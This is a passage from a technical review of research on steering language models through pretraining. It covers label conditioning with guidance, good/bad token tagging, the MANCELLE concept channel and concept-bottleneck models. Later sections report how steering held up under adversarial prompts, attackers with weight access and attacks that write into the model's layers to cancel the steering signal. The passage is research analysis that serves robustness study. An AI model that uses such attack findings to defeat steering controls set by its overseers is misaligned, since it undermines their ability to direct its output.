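| Health, top quality score | 8.20 → 8.20 → 8.69 | 8.37 → 8.22 → 8.09 |
| History, address of an encyclopedia | 5.70 → 5.80 → 6.73 | 4.88 → 5.60 → 6.45 |
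| History, topic and format | 5.35 → 5.23 → 7.15 | 5.19 → 5.95 → 6.04 |
| History, top quality score | 5.36 → 5.67 → 6.45 | 5.52 → 5.68 → 7.04 |

With guidance, the label-trained model scored higher than the standard model in five of the six comparisons. The largest gap was for the health topic label, at 9.07 against 7.66. The standard model scored higher only for the quality label on history prompts, at 7.04 against 6.45. On average, raising γ from 1 to 1.5 added about 0.9 points in the label-trained models and 0.4 in the standard one.

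For each subject, the standard model's three scores without a label come from the same prompts, so they should differ only by chance. They range from 7.75 to 8.37 for health and from 4.88 to 5.52 for history, a spread of about 0.6 points. Only the advantages for topic labels, 1.4 points for health and 1.1 for history, are clearly larger than that. The standard model's advantage with the quality label is about the size of the spread, as are two of the other differences.

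The reported standard deviations, mostly 0.1 to 0.3, come from running the evaluation three times, so they don't measure how much the results would change with another 50 prompts, a different judge or another training run. A single judge could also have a consistent preference that repeating the evaluation can't reveal. One guided answer about balance problems in older people, largely a list of diseases, scored 9.0 for being the most comprehensive. The judge scored the quality of the text and did not separately rate how well it matched the label.

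A stranger example shows more plainly that the label's influence grows with γ, here at the expense of historical accuracy. The researchers gave the topic-trained model the label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, and the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At γ = 1, the model wrote that the assassins feared his power, then drifted into Roman clothing. At γ = 2, it attributed the assassination to his taste in makeup, and at γ = 4, to his wearing too much jewellery.

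The comparison changes one main ingredient of training, so it is stronger evidence about training history than any comparison between released models. But label training taught the models both to use labels and to predict text when the label was empty. Swapping in the standard model's unconditional prediction, as the image researchers did with base models, would show which one mattered. Also, if the standard model received the same markers around the label, which its training text did not contain, some of its disadvantage could come from unfamiliar symbols.

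The quality label may have given guidance little difference to amplify, because a quality filter had already limited the training data to documents with scores of 3, 4 and 5. Guidance towards a 5 therefore contrasts very educational text with text that was already educational. The topic and format labels, by contrast, distinguished up to 576 kinds of document.

### When labels do harm

Training with labels can also make a model worse at predicting without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on artificial languages so that they knew exactly what each label meant. Five choices between two sets of rules produced 32 grammars. In half the training examples, the model saw labels for none, one, three or all five of the choices, and in the other half they masked every label. The researchers then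 gave the model the start of a sequence without labels and measured how often it completed the sequence grammatically.

| Labels shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

After a short prompt, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. With longer prompts they recovered, and some did better than the model trained without labels. The reason appears when the prediction without a label is written as a sum over all the possible labels j:

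p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j)·p(j | x)

Labels make it easier to learn p(y | x, j), the probability of continuation y given prompt x and a known grammar j. But the model gets less training in inferring the grammar from the prompt, p(j | x), which is easy only when the prompt is long. The average next-token loss without labels was almost the same in all four models, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual measure of training progress.

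The result from Higuchi and colleagues is relevant to guidance, which they did not test, because p(y | x) is the unconditional prediction in the CFG formula. Even leaving out the labels half the time did not keep this prediction from getting worse after short prompts. The problem is less severe with natural text. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, models trained with web addresses scored about the same as the standard model when the prompt had no worked examples (46.9 against 46.7), and better when it had five (47.8 against 46.7).

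That study also found that topic labels were the best for guidance, but only web addresses made training faster. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that more detailed quality scores and topic descriptions also made training faster. Its quality scores were at least ten times as fine as the earlier ones, and its topic descriptions were written freely by a language model. To match the standard model's performance after 100 billion tokens, a model needed 60 billion with the fine quality scores or 80 billion with the fine topic descriptions. The coarse versions still made no noticeable difference.

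Probes also predicted a document's topic more accurately from the activations of label-trained models, even when the label was left empty. Finer labels improved accuracy slightly further. Label training therefore changes what a model represents as well as how it responds to labels. Finer labels might also make guidance more effective, but the follow-up did not repeat the guidance test.

With labels like these, however detailed, developers must decide before pretraining what users will be able to control. *Steerable by Design* describes an attempt to loosen this restriction by training with hundreds of labels that users can combine.

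## Can control be built in during pretraining?

Castillo and colleagues built on an earlier experiment with only two labels. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence of their training text, then put a "good" or "bad" token before each one. The model learned what kind of text follows each token, so prompting it with the good token made acceptable text much more likely.

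### Two labels for every sentence

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They ran separate experiments for three goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python that follows a standard style guide. In the Python experiment, they tagged each line of code. A toxicity classifier gave text from an ordinary model an average toxicity probability of 1.41%, and text from a model trained on tagged data 0.11%. The same classifier had labelled the training data, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

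Deleting the worst documents was the strongest alternative to tagging. It worked slightly better for Python style, but for two of the three goals it damaged the models' general abilities more than any other method did. Tagging keeps the bad text in training, so the model can learn from it without imitating it by default. The later experiment with 4chan data also suggests that keeping bad text in training can help.

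Tags worked better when training included them from the start. For personal information, the violation rate was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 when tagging began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. But models with tags from the start also saw two to ten times as many tagged tokens, so the improvement could come from tagging earlier, tagging more, or both.

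This approach has two limitations. Developers must choose the tag before pretraining, as with other labels. Anything a user writes later can also compete with the tag, because both are part of the same stream of tokens.

### A channel that the text can't change

Castillo and colleagues tried to remove both limitations in two models, MANCELLE-3B and MANCELLE-400M, named for their approximate number of parameters. They prepared the training data for the larger one as follows:

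1. They cut each document into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. They ran each segment by itself through Gemma 3 4B, an existing language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into about 65,000 features.
3. They discarded features that were inconsistent or hard to interpret and grouped similar ones. This left 844 units, each with a description in words.
4. For each segment, they listed some of the most active units as positive and some other units as negative, about a dozen of each on average. Units missing from the list carry no information either way.

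An encoder network processes this list. A second network, the decoder, writes the text and reads the encoder's output through cross-attention, which is attention to another network's activations. The encoder receives no input from the decoder, so nothing in the text can change how the encoder represents a given signal.

During training, the signal describes the segment that the decoder is about to predict. That segment doesn't exist yet when the model generates new text, so the decoder also learns to predict which units will be active next, and these predictions serve as the signal. To steer the model, a user replaces some or all of the predicted units with units that represent a chosen concept.

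One way to find those units is to average each unit's activity over texts that express the concept and subtract its average over texts that don't. This is the usual difference of means, computed on the units rather than on the activations of the model being steered. Another way is to write a one-sentence description, which a small network converts into a signal.

In one example, the team asked MANCELLE-3B why Kobe beef is so expensive and set the signal to loans and mortgages at full strength. The answer discussed liquidity premiums, credit risk and the returns that lenders expect.

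### Why training makes the model use the signal

Let C be the context, Y the next segment and F the signal that describes it. If p is the true distribution of text and q is the model's prediction, the average loss on a segment is

loss = H(Y | C, F) + E[D(p(· | C, F) ‖ q(· | C, F))]

The entropy H(Y | C, F) is the uncertainty about the segment that remains for a perfect predictor given both the context and the signal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's prediction matches the true distribution and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible loss is H(Y | C, F).

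A model that ignores the signal can't get below H(Y | C), the uncertainty that remains when only the context is known. The difference between the two limits is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

This is the conditional mutual information, or how much the signal adds to what the context already reveals about the next segment. Training rewards the model for using the signal when this quantity is large, but not when the context already provides the same information.

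That is a problem in ordinary documents, because the topic of a paragraph is usually obvious from the one before. Suppose all text is about either cooking or law, the signal gives the topic, and the topic stays the same from one segment to the next 99% of the time. The signal then adds only about 0.08 bits of information about the next segment's topic.

Castillo and colleagues made the context less reliable by splicing documents. At 15% of segment boundaries, they replaced the rest of the document with a piece of another one. In the cooking and law example, if half of these splices change the topic, it changes at about 8% of all boundaries. The signal then carries 0.41 bits, about five times as much as without splicing. At each splice, they also chose as negative units those that the original continuation would have activated most strongly compared with the new one, so that these units indicate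 what is not coming next.

Splicing helped only moderately. In a comparison of earlier 400-million-parameter training runs, it raised the concept score at full strength by 12.2% without affecting fluency. Most of the model's steerability must therefore come from other parts of the design.

The same argument could explain why Korbak and colleagues found that tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. A reader can often guess a document's label after a few sentences, so the label adds little information.

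The argument applies only to signals that correctly describe the coming text, while a user who steers the model may supply one that conflicts with the context. When the model predicts its own signal, that prediction comes entirely from the context, so it adds no information and can't lower the loss. Training does produce a decoder whose output depends on the signal.

The team strengthened that dependence by fine-tuning on about 361,000 conversations in which another language model had written each reply around a randomly chosen concept. The encoder received a signal computed from the reply itself.

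### Strong steering at three billion parameters

The table compares MANCELLE-3B with steered versions of Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The concept and quality columns show AxBench scores from 0 to 2, and quality combines fluency and instruction-following. The last column gives the share of the concept score that remained under adversarial prompts from an attacker who could see only the model's replies. It comes from a separate test on half of the 100 concepts.

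| Model | How the team steered it | Concept | Quality | Concept score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Channel, signal from examples | 1.31 | 1.19 | 92% |
| MANCELLE-3B | Channel, signal from a description | 1.14 | 1.15 | 88% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Weak steering vector | 0.50 | 1.01 | 71% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Strong steering vector | 1.11 | 0.03 | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | Separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.89 | 1.38 | 70% |
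| Pythia 2.8B | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.39 | 76% |
| Pythia 2.8B, also fine-tuned on the steered conversations | Prompt | 1.61 | 1.35 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.70 | 26% |

Without steering, MANCELLE-3B's replies scored 0.27 for the concept, because related words sometimes appear by chance. The score stayed close to 0.27 until the steering signal reached half strength, then rose quickly. At full strength, MANCELLE-3B scored higher than every method applied to the ordinary Pythia model.

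Prompting Qwen gave about the same concept score as MANCELLE-3B's channel (the difference of 0.11 is within the margin of error), but Qwen's replies were considerably better. Qwen had trained on more than 20 times as many tokens as MANCELLE-3B and had far more extensive post-training.

The second-to-last row of the table shows that strong steering doesn't require special pretraining. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Pythia model on the same steered conversations, with an instruction naming the concept in each prompt. This model had a higher concept score and better text than MANCELLE-3B. They point out that the comparison favours the Pythia model, because it received the same kind of instruction in training and in the test. MANCELLE-3B had learned from signals computed from the replies, which weren't available in the test.

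The scores depend on a judge model. Its concept ratings exactly matched human raters' 60% of the time, while human raters matched one another 54% of the time. The judge was stricter than people about fluency, so the quality scores are better for ranking methods than for estimating how good a reader would find the text.

### What the channel adds when someone works against it

MANCELLE-3B's main advantage appears under adversarial prompts. It kept 88% to 92% of its concept score, while the score from prompting Qwen fell from 1.24 to 0.32, or 26% of its original value. The percentage kept can make weak methods look better than they are, because their scores have little room to fall. For example, prompting the ordinary Pythia model kept 76% of its score, but that score started at only 0.45.

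Against this attacker, the Pythia model fine-tuned on steered conversations still did well, ending with a score of 1.41 compared with 1.23 for MANCELLE-3B. MANCELLE-3B did better against attackers who had access to the model's weights but could still change only its input. It kept 81% to 92% of its concept score and never fell below 0.97, while the fine-tuned Pythia kept about a third and ended at 0.56.

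Fine-tuning an ordinary model can therefore make steering strong, but in these tests it didn't make steering as robust as pretraining with a separate channel did. The difference might come from the channel, the early training, or both. Adding an encoder to a finished Pythia model and training the channel only during fine-tuning would help show which matters.

The protection also depends on what an attacker can access. When Castillo and colleagues let an attack write directly into 14 of MANCELLE-3B's layers, the model's concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38.

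### The matched experiment with 400 million parameters

The experiment with MANCELLE-400M is better evidence of what conditional pretraining does, because Pythia and Qwen differ from MANCELLE-3B in many other ways. Castillo and colleagues trained two ordinary decoder-only models to compare with MANCELLE-400M. One has 399 million parameters, close to MANCELLE-400M's 412 million. The other has 286 million and is identical to MANCELLE-400M's decoder, except that it has no cross-attention.

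Using two control models matters because the encoder takes up parameters. A single control model can match either the total parameter count or the decoder's size, but not both.

The team trained all three models on the same 19.7 million documents with the same token vocabulary. It used the same optimiser settings, apart from weight decay, and fine-tuned the models on the same conversations. The table gives each method's result at the strength that maximised its concept score.

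| Model | How the team steered it | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-400M | Channel, signal from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| MANCELLE-400M | Channel, signal from a description | 1.45 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| 399M control | Steering vector | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 399M control | Separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 399M control | Prompt | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
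| 286M control | Steering vector | 1.37 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 286M control | Separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.86 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 286M control | Prompt | 0.84 | 1.45 | 0.89 |

The steering vectors matched the channel's concept score only when they made the text unreadable. Prompting and fine-tuning kept the text readable but moved it much less towards the concept. The two control models gave nearly the same results, so neither parameter count nor decoder size explains the gap. After adversarial prompts, MANCELLE-400M still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 with a signal from examples, while no method on either control model scored above 0.93.

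This is strong evidence that the whole training recipe makes a model more steerable, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. MANCELLE-400M differs from the controls in its encoder, its signals and its extra task of predicting the next segment's units. There are smaller differences too, such as how the team divided the documents into training sequences. The team used weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, only for the controls, and the listed settings include splicing only for MANCELLE-400M. The difference in splicing shouldn't have put the controls at a disadvantage, because splicing seemed to make decoder-only models slightly harder to steer.

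A more serious limitation is that no control was trained to follow a concept in its prompt. The controls trained on the steered conversations, but without any signal of the concept behind each reply, such as when a reply about clothes was full of references to rental equipment. Only MANCELLE-400M received that signal. In the larger Pythia model, fine-tuning with the concept in the prompt raised the concept score from 0.45 to 1.61. The same training might bring a 400-million-parameter control much closer to MANCELLE-400M, at least when nobody is attacking the model.

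### What it costs

MANCELLE-3B scored 0.317 and the fine-tuned Pythia model scored 0.338 on a combined measure of six benchmarks, where guessing would score about zero. Castillo and colleagues attribute this small gap to repeated data, because they trained MANCELLE-3B on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times.

The loss was larger in the matched experiment, where MANCELLE-400M scored 0.154 and the controls scored 0.221 and 0.213. Repeated data is unlikely to explain this, because the listed settings imply that MANCELLE-400M went through its data about 2.9 times and the larger control about 2.4 times. A smaller decoder can't explain it either, because the 286-million-parameter control has the same decoder.

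Some of the loss may come from the answer format. MANCELLE-400M scored 21% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, and earlier versions of the larger model had struggled to answer with a single letter. But MANCELLE-400M also did poorly on programming problems, which aren't multiple choice. It solved 1.2% of them, compared with 10.4% for the larger control.

Labelling also requires a lot of computation and storage. The labelled data for MANCELLE-3B takes up 2.7 terabytes, and producing it used 5% to 10% of the computing budget. Repeating the data during training reduced the amount of labelling needed. Labelling enough text to train for the same length of time without repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

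The vocabulary of 844 units gives users far more choice than two tags, but signals made from descriptions don't handle negation well. Describing the absence of a concept made the model write about that concept more. Reversing the positive signal suppressed the concept much better.

### Giving every concept its own direction

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built concepts into the model's activations instead of giving it a separate channel. Their Steerling-8B is a text diffusion model with eight billion parameters. An automatic annotator labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Between the last transformer layer and the output matrix, the researchers placed a module that rewrites each activation as a sum:

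h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ + u + ε

Kᵢ is a learned vector for concept i, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active the model predicts that concept to be. The vector u represents concepts that have no label, and ε is the remainder. Logits are a linear function of h, so each concept's contribution to every logit can be calculated exactly. Models with this structure are called concept bottleneck models.

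Each labelled concept therefore has a known direction with a known effect on the output. Steerling-8B was still hard to steer when pretraining ended, so good geometry was not enough. When the researchers added a concept's vector to the activations over a range of layers before the module, text quality dropped substantially, and about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the steering.

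They attribute both problems to the absence of added vectors during pretraining. The model had learned to read concepts inside the module, but not to pass on a vector inserted several layers earlier.

During short phases of later training, they then added concept vectors at tokens that expressed the matching concept. One term in the loss, −log k_c, trained the model to activate the right concept c. Another trained it to give more probability to words typical of that concept. To measure the effect, they ran the same 10-billion-token stage with and without these phases.

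| Steerling-8B checkpoint | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, without practice | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, with practice | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| After the full 150 billion more tokens, with practice | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Ordinary further training accounted for most of the rise in concept score. Practice mainly improved the steered text and had little effect on general benchmarks. Models can apparently learn to tolerate interventions better, as when models trained to detect steering vectors stayed fluent under strong steering. The scores compare versions of one model, so they don't show whether an ordinary model of that size would be harder to steer.

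Adding a concept to a text is also easier than correcting a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) replaced Steerling-8B's predicted concept activations with chosen values and tested other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. It reports that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the relevant information could be read almost perfectly from their activations. It came out five months before Madsen and colleagues' paper, so it may have used a version of Steerling-8B without the steering practice.

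### When the model supplies its own concepts

In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict sparse-autoencoder features taken from a small GPT-2 model. The models compressed the predicted features into a vector and inserted it between their ordinary activations. A 1.38-billion-parameter model trained this way performed as well as an ordinarily trained one, using 21.5% fewer training tokens.

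This method differs from MANCELLE in the information its inserted vector carries. The vector is calculated from the context, so it gives the model no information about the next token that the context doesn't already contain. The model may still benefit from the extra training target and computation, but it has less to gain from relying on the vector when the vector conflicts with the context.

Tack and colleagues support their claim about steering only with examples. When they amplified a feature for website addresses, the model responded to a prompt about buying tickets with "Ticketmaster.com". They report no scores for how often steering works or how it affects text quality.

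Developers can also add a concept layer after pretraining. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes adding one to Llama 3 8B with little change in how well the model predicts text, and concludes that a form of adversarial training was essential for control. So here, too, the training had to make the output depend on the units that detect a concept, because having those units wasn't enough.

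### A trained channel or better geometry?

Training can make a model more steerable either by giving ordinary steering vectors a cleaner direction to use or by teaching the model to respond to a new kind of input. The 4chan experiment is evidence of the first, because Li and colleagues applied the same activation intervention to every model and changed only the training data. The MANCELLE results are evidence of the second. Castillo and colleagues steered their own models through the channel but used other methods on the controls, so the gap between them doesn't show that MANCELLE's activations are better organised.

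In one test, they did modify the activations. They pushed against the steering along each concept's difference-of-means direction, three-quarters of the way through the network, and scaled the push to the typical length of each model's activations. The table shows how much of the concept score they could remove while keeping at least 80% of the text's original fluency.

| Model | How the team steered it | Concept score removed |
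|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Channel, signal from examples | 39% |
| MANCELLE-3B | Channel, signal from a description | 23% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Separate fine-tuning for each concept | 43% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Prompt | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Separate fine-tuning for each concept | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Prompt | 11% |

MANCELLE-3B was no harder to disrupt this way than the other models, and prompting held up better. This makes sense if the signal enters through a protected channel but affects the text through the same residual stream as everything else. Someone with access to the activations can then cancel the signal's effect, even though the text can't rewrite the signal itself.

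The results also give no clear sign of better geometry. If MANCELLE-3B had unusually clean concept directions, subtracting one should have removed more of the concept for the same loss of fluency. Subtraction removed about as much as it did in the models fine-tuned for each concept. But the models had reached their concept scores in different ways, so the percentages are hard to compare.

A direct test would be to add ordinary steering vectors to MANCELLE-400M and both controls while MANCELLE-400M's channel carries only the model's own predictions. If the vectors worked better in MANCELLE-400M, conditional pretraining would have improved the geometry of its activations as well. If they worked equally well in all three models, the gain would come from the channel alone.
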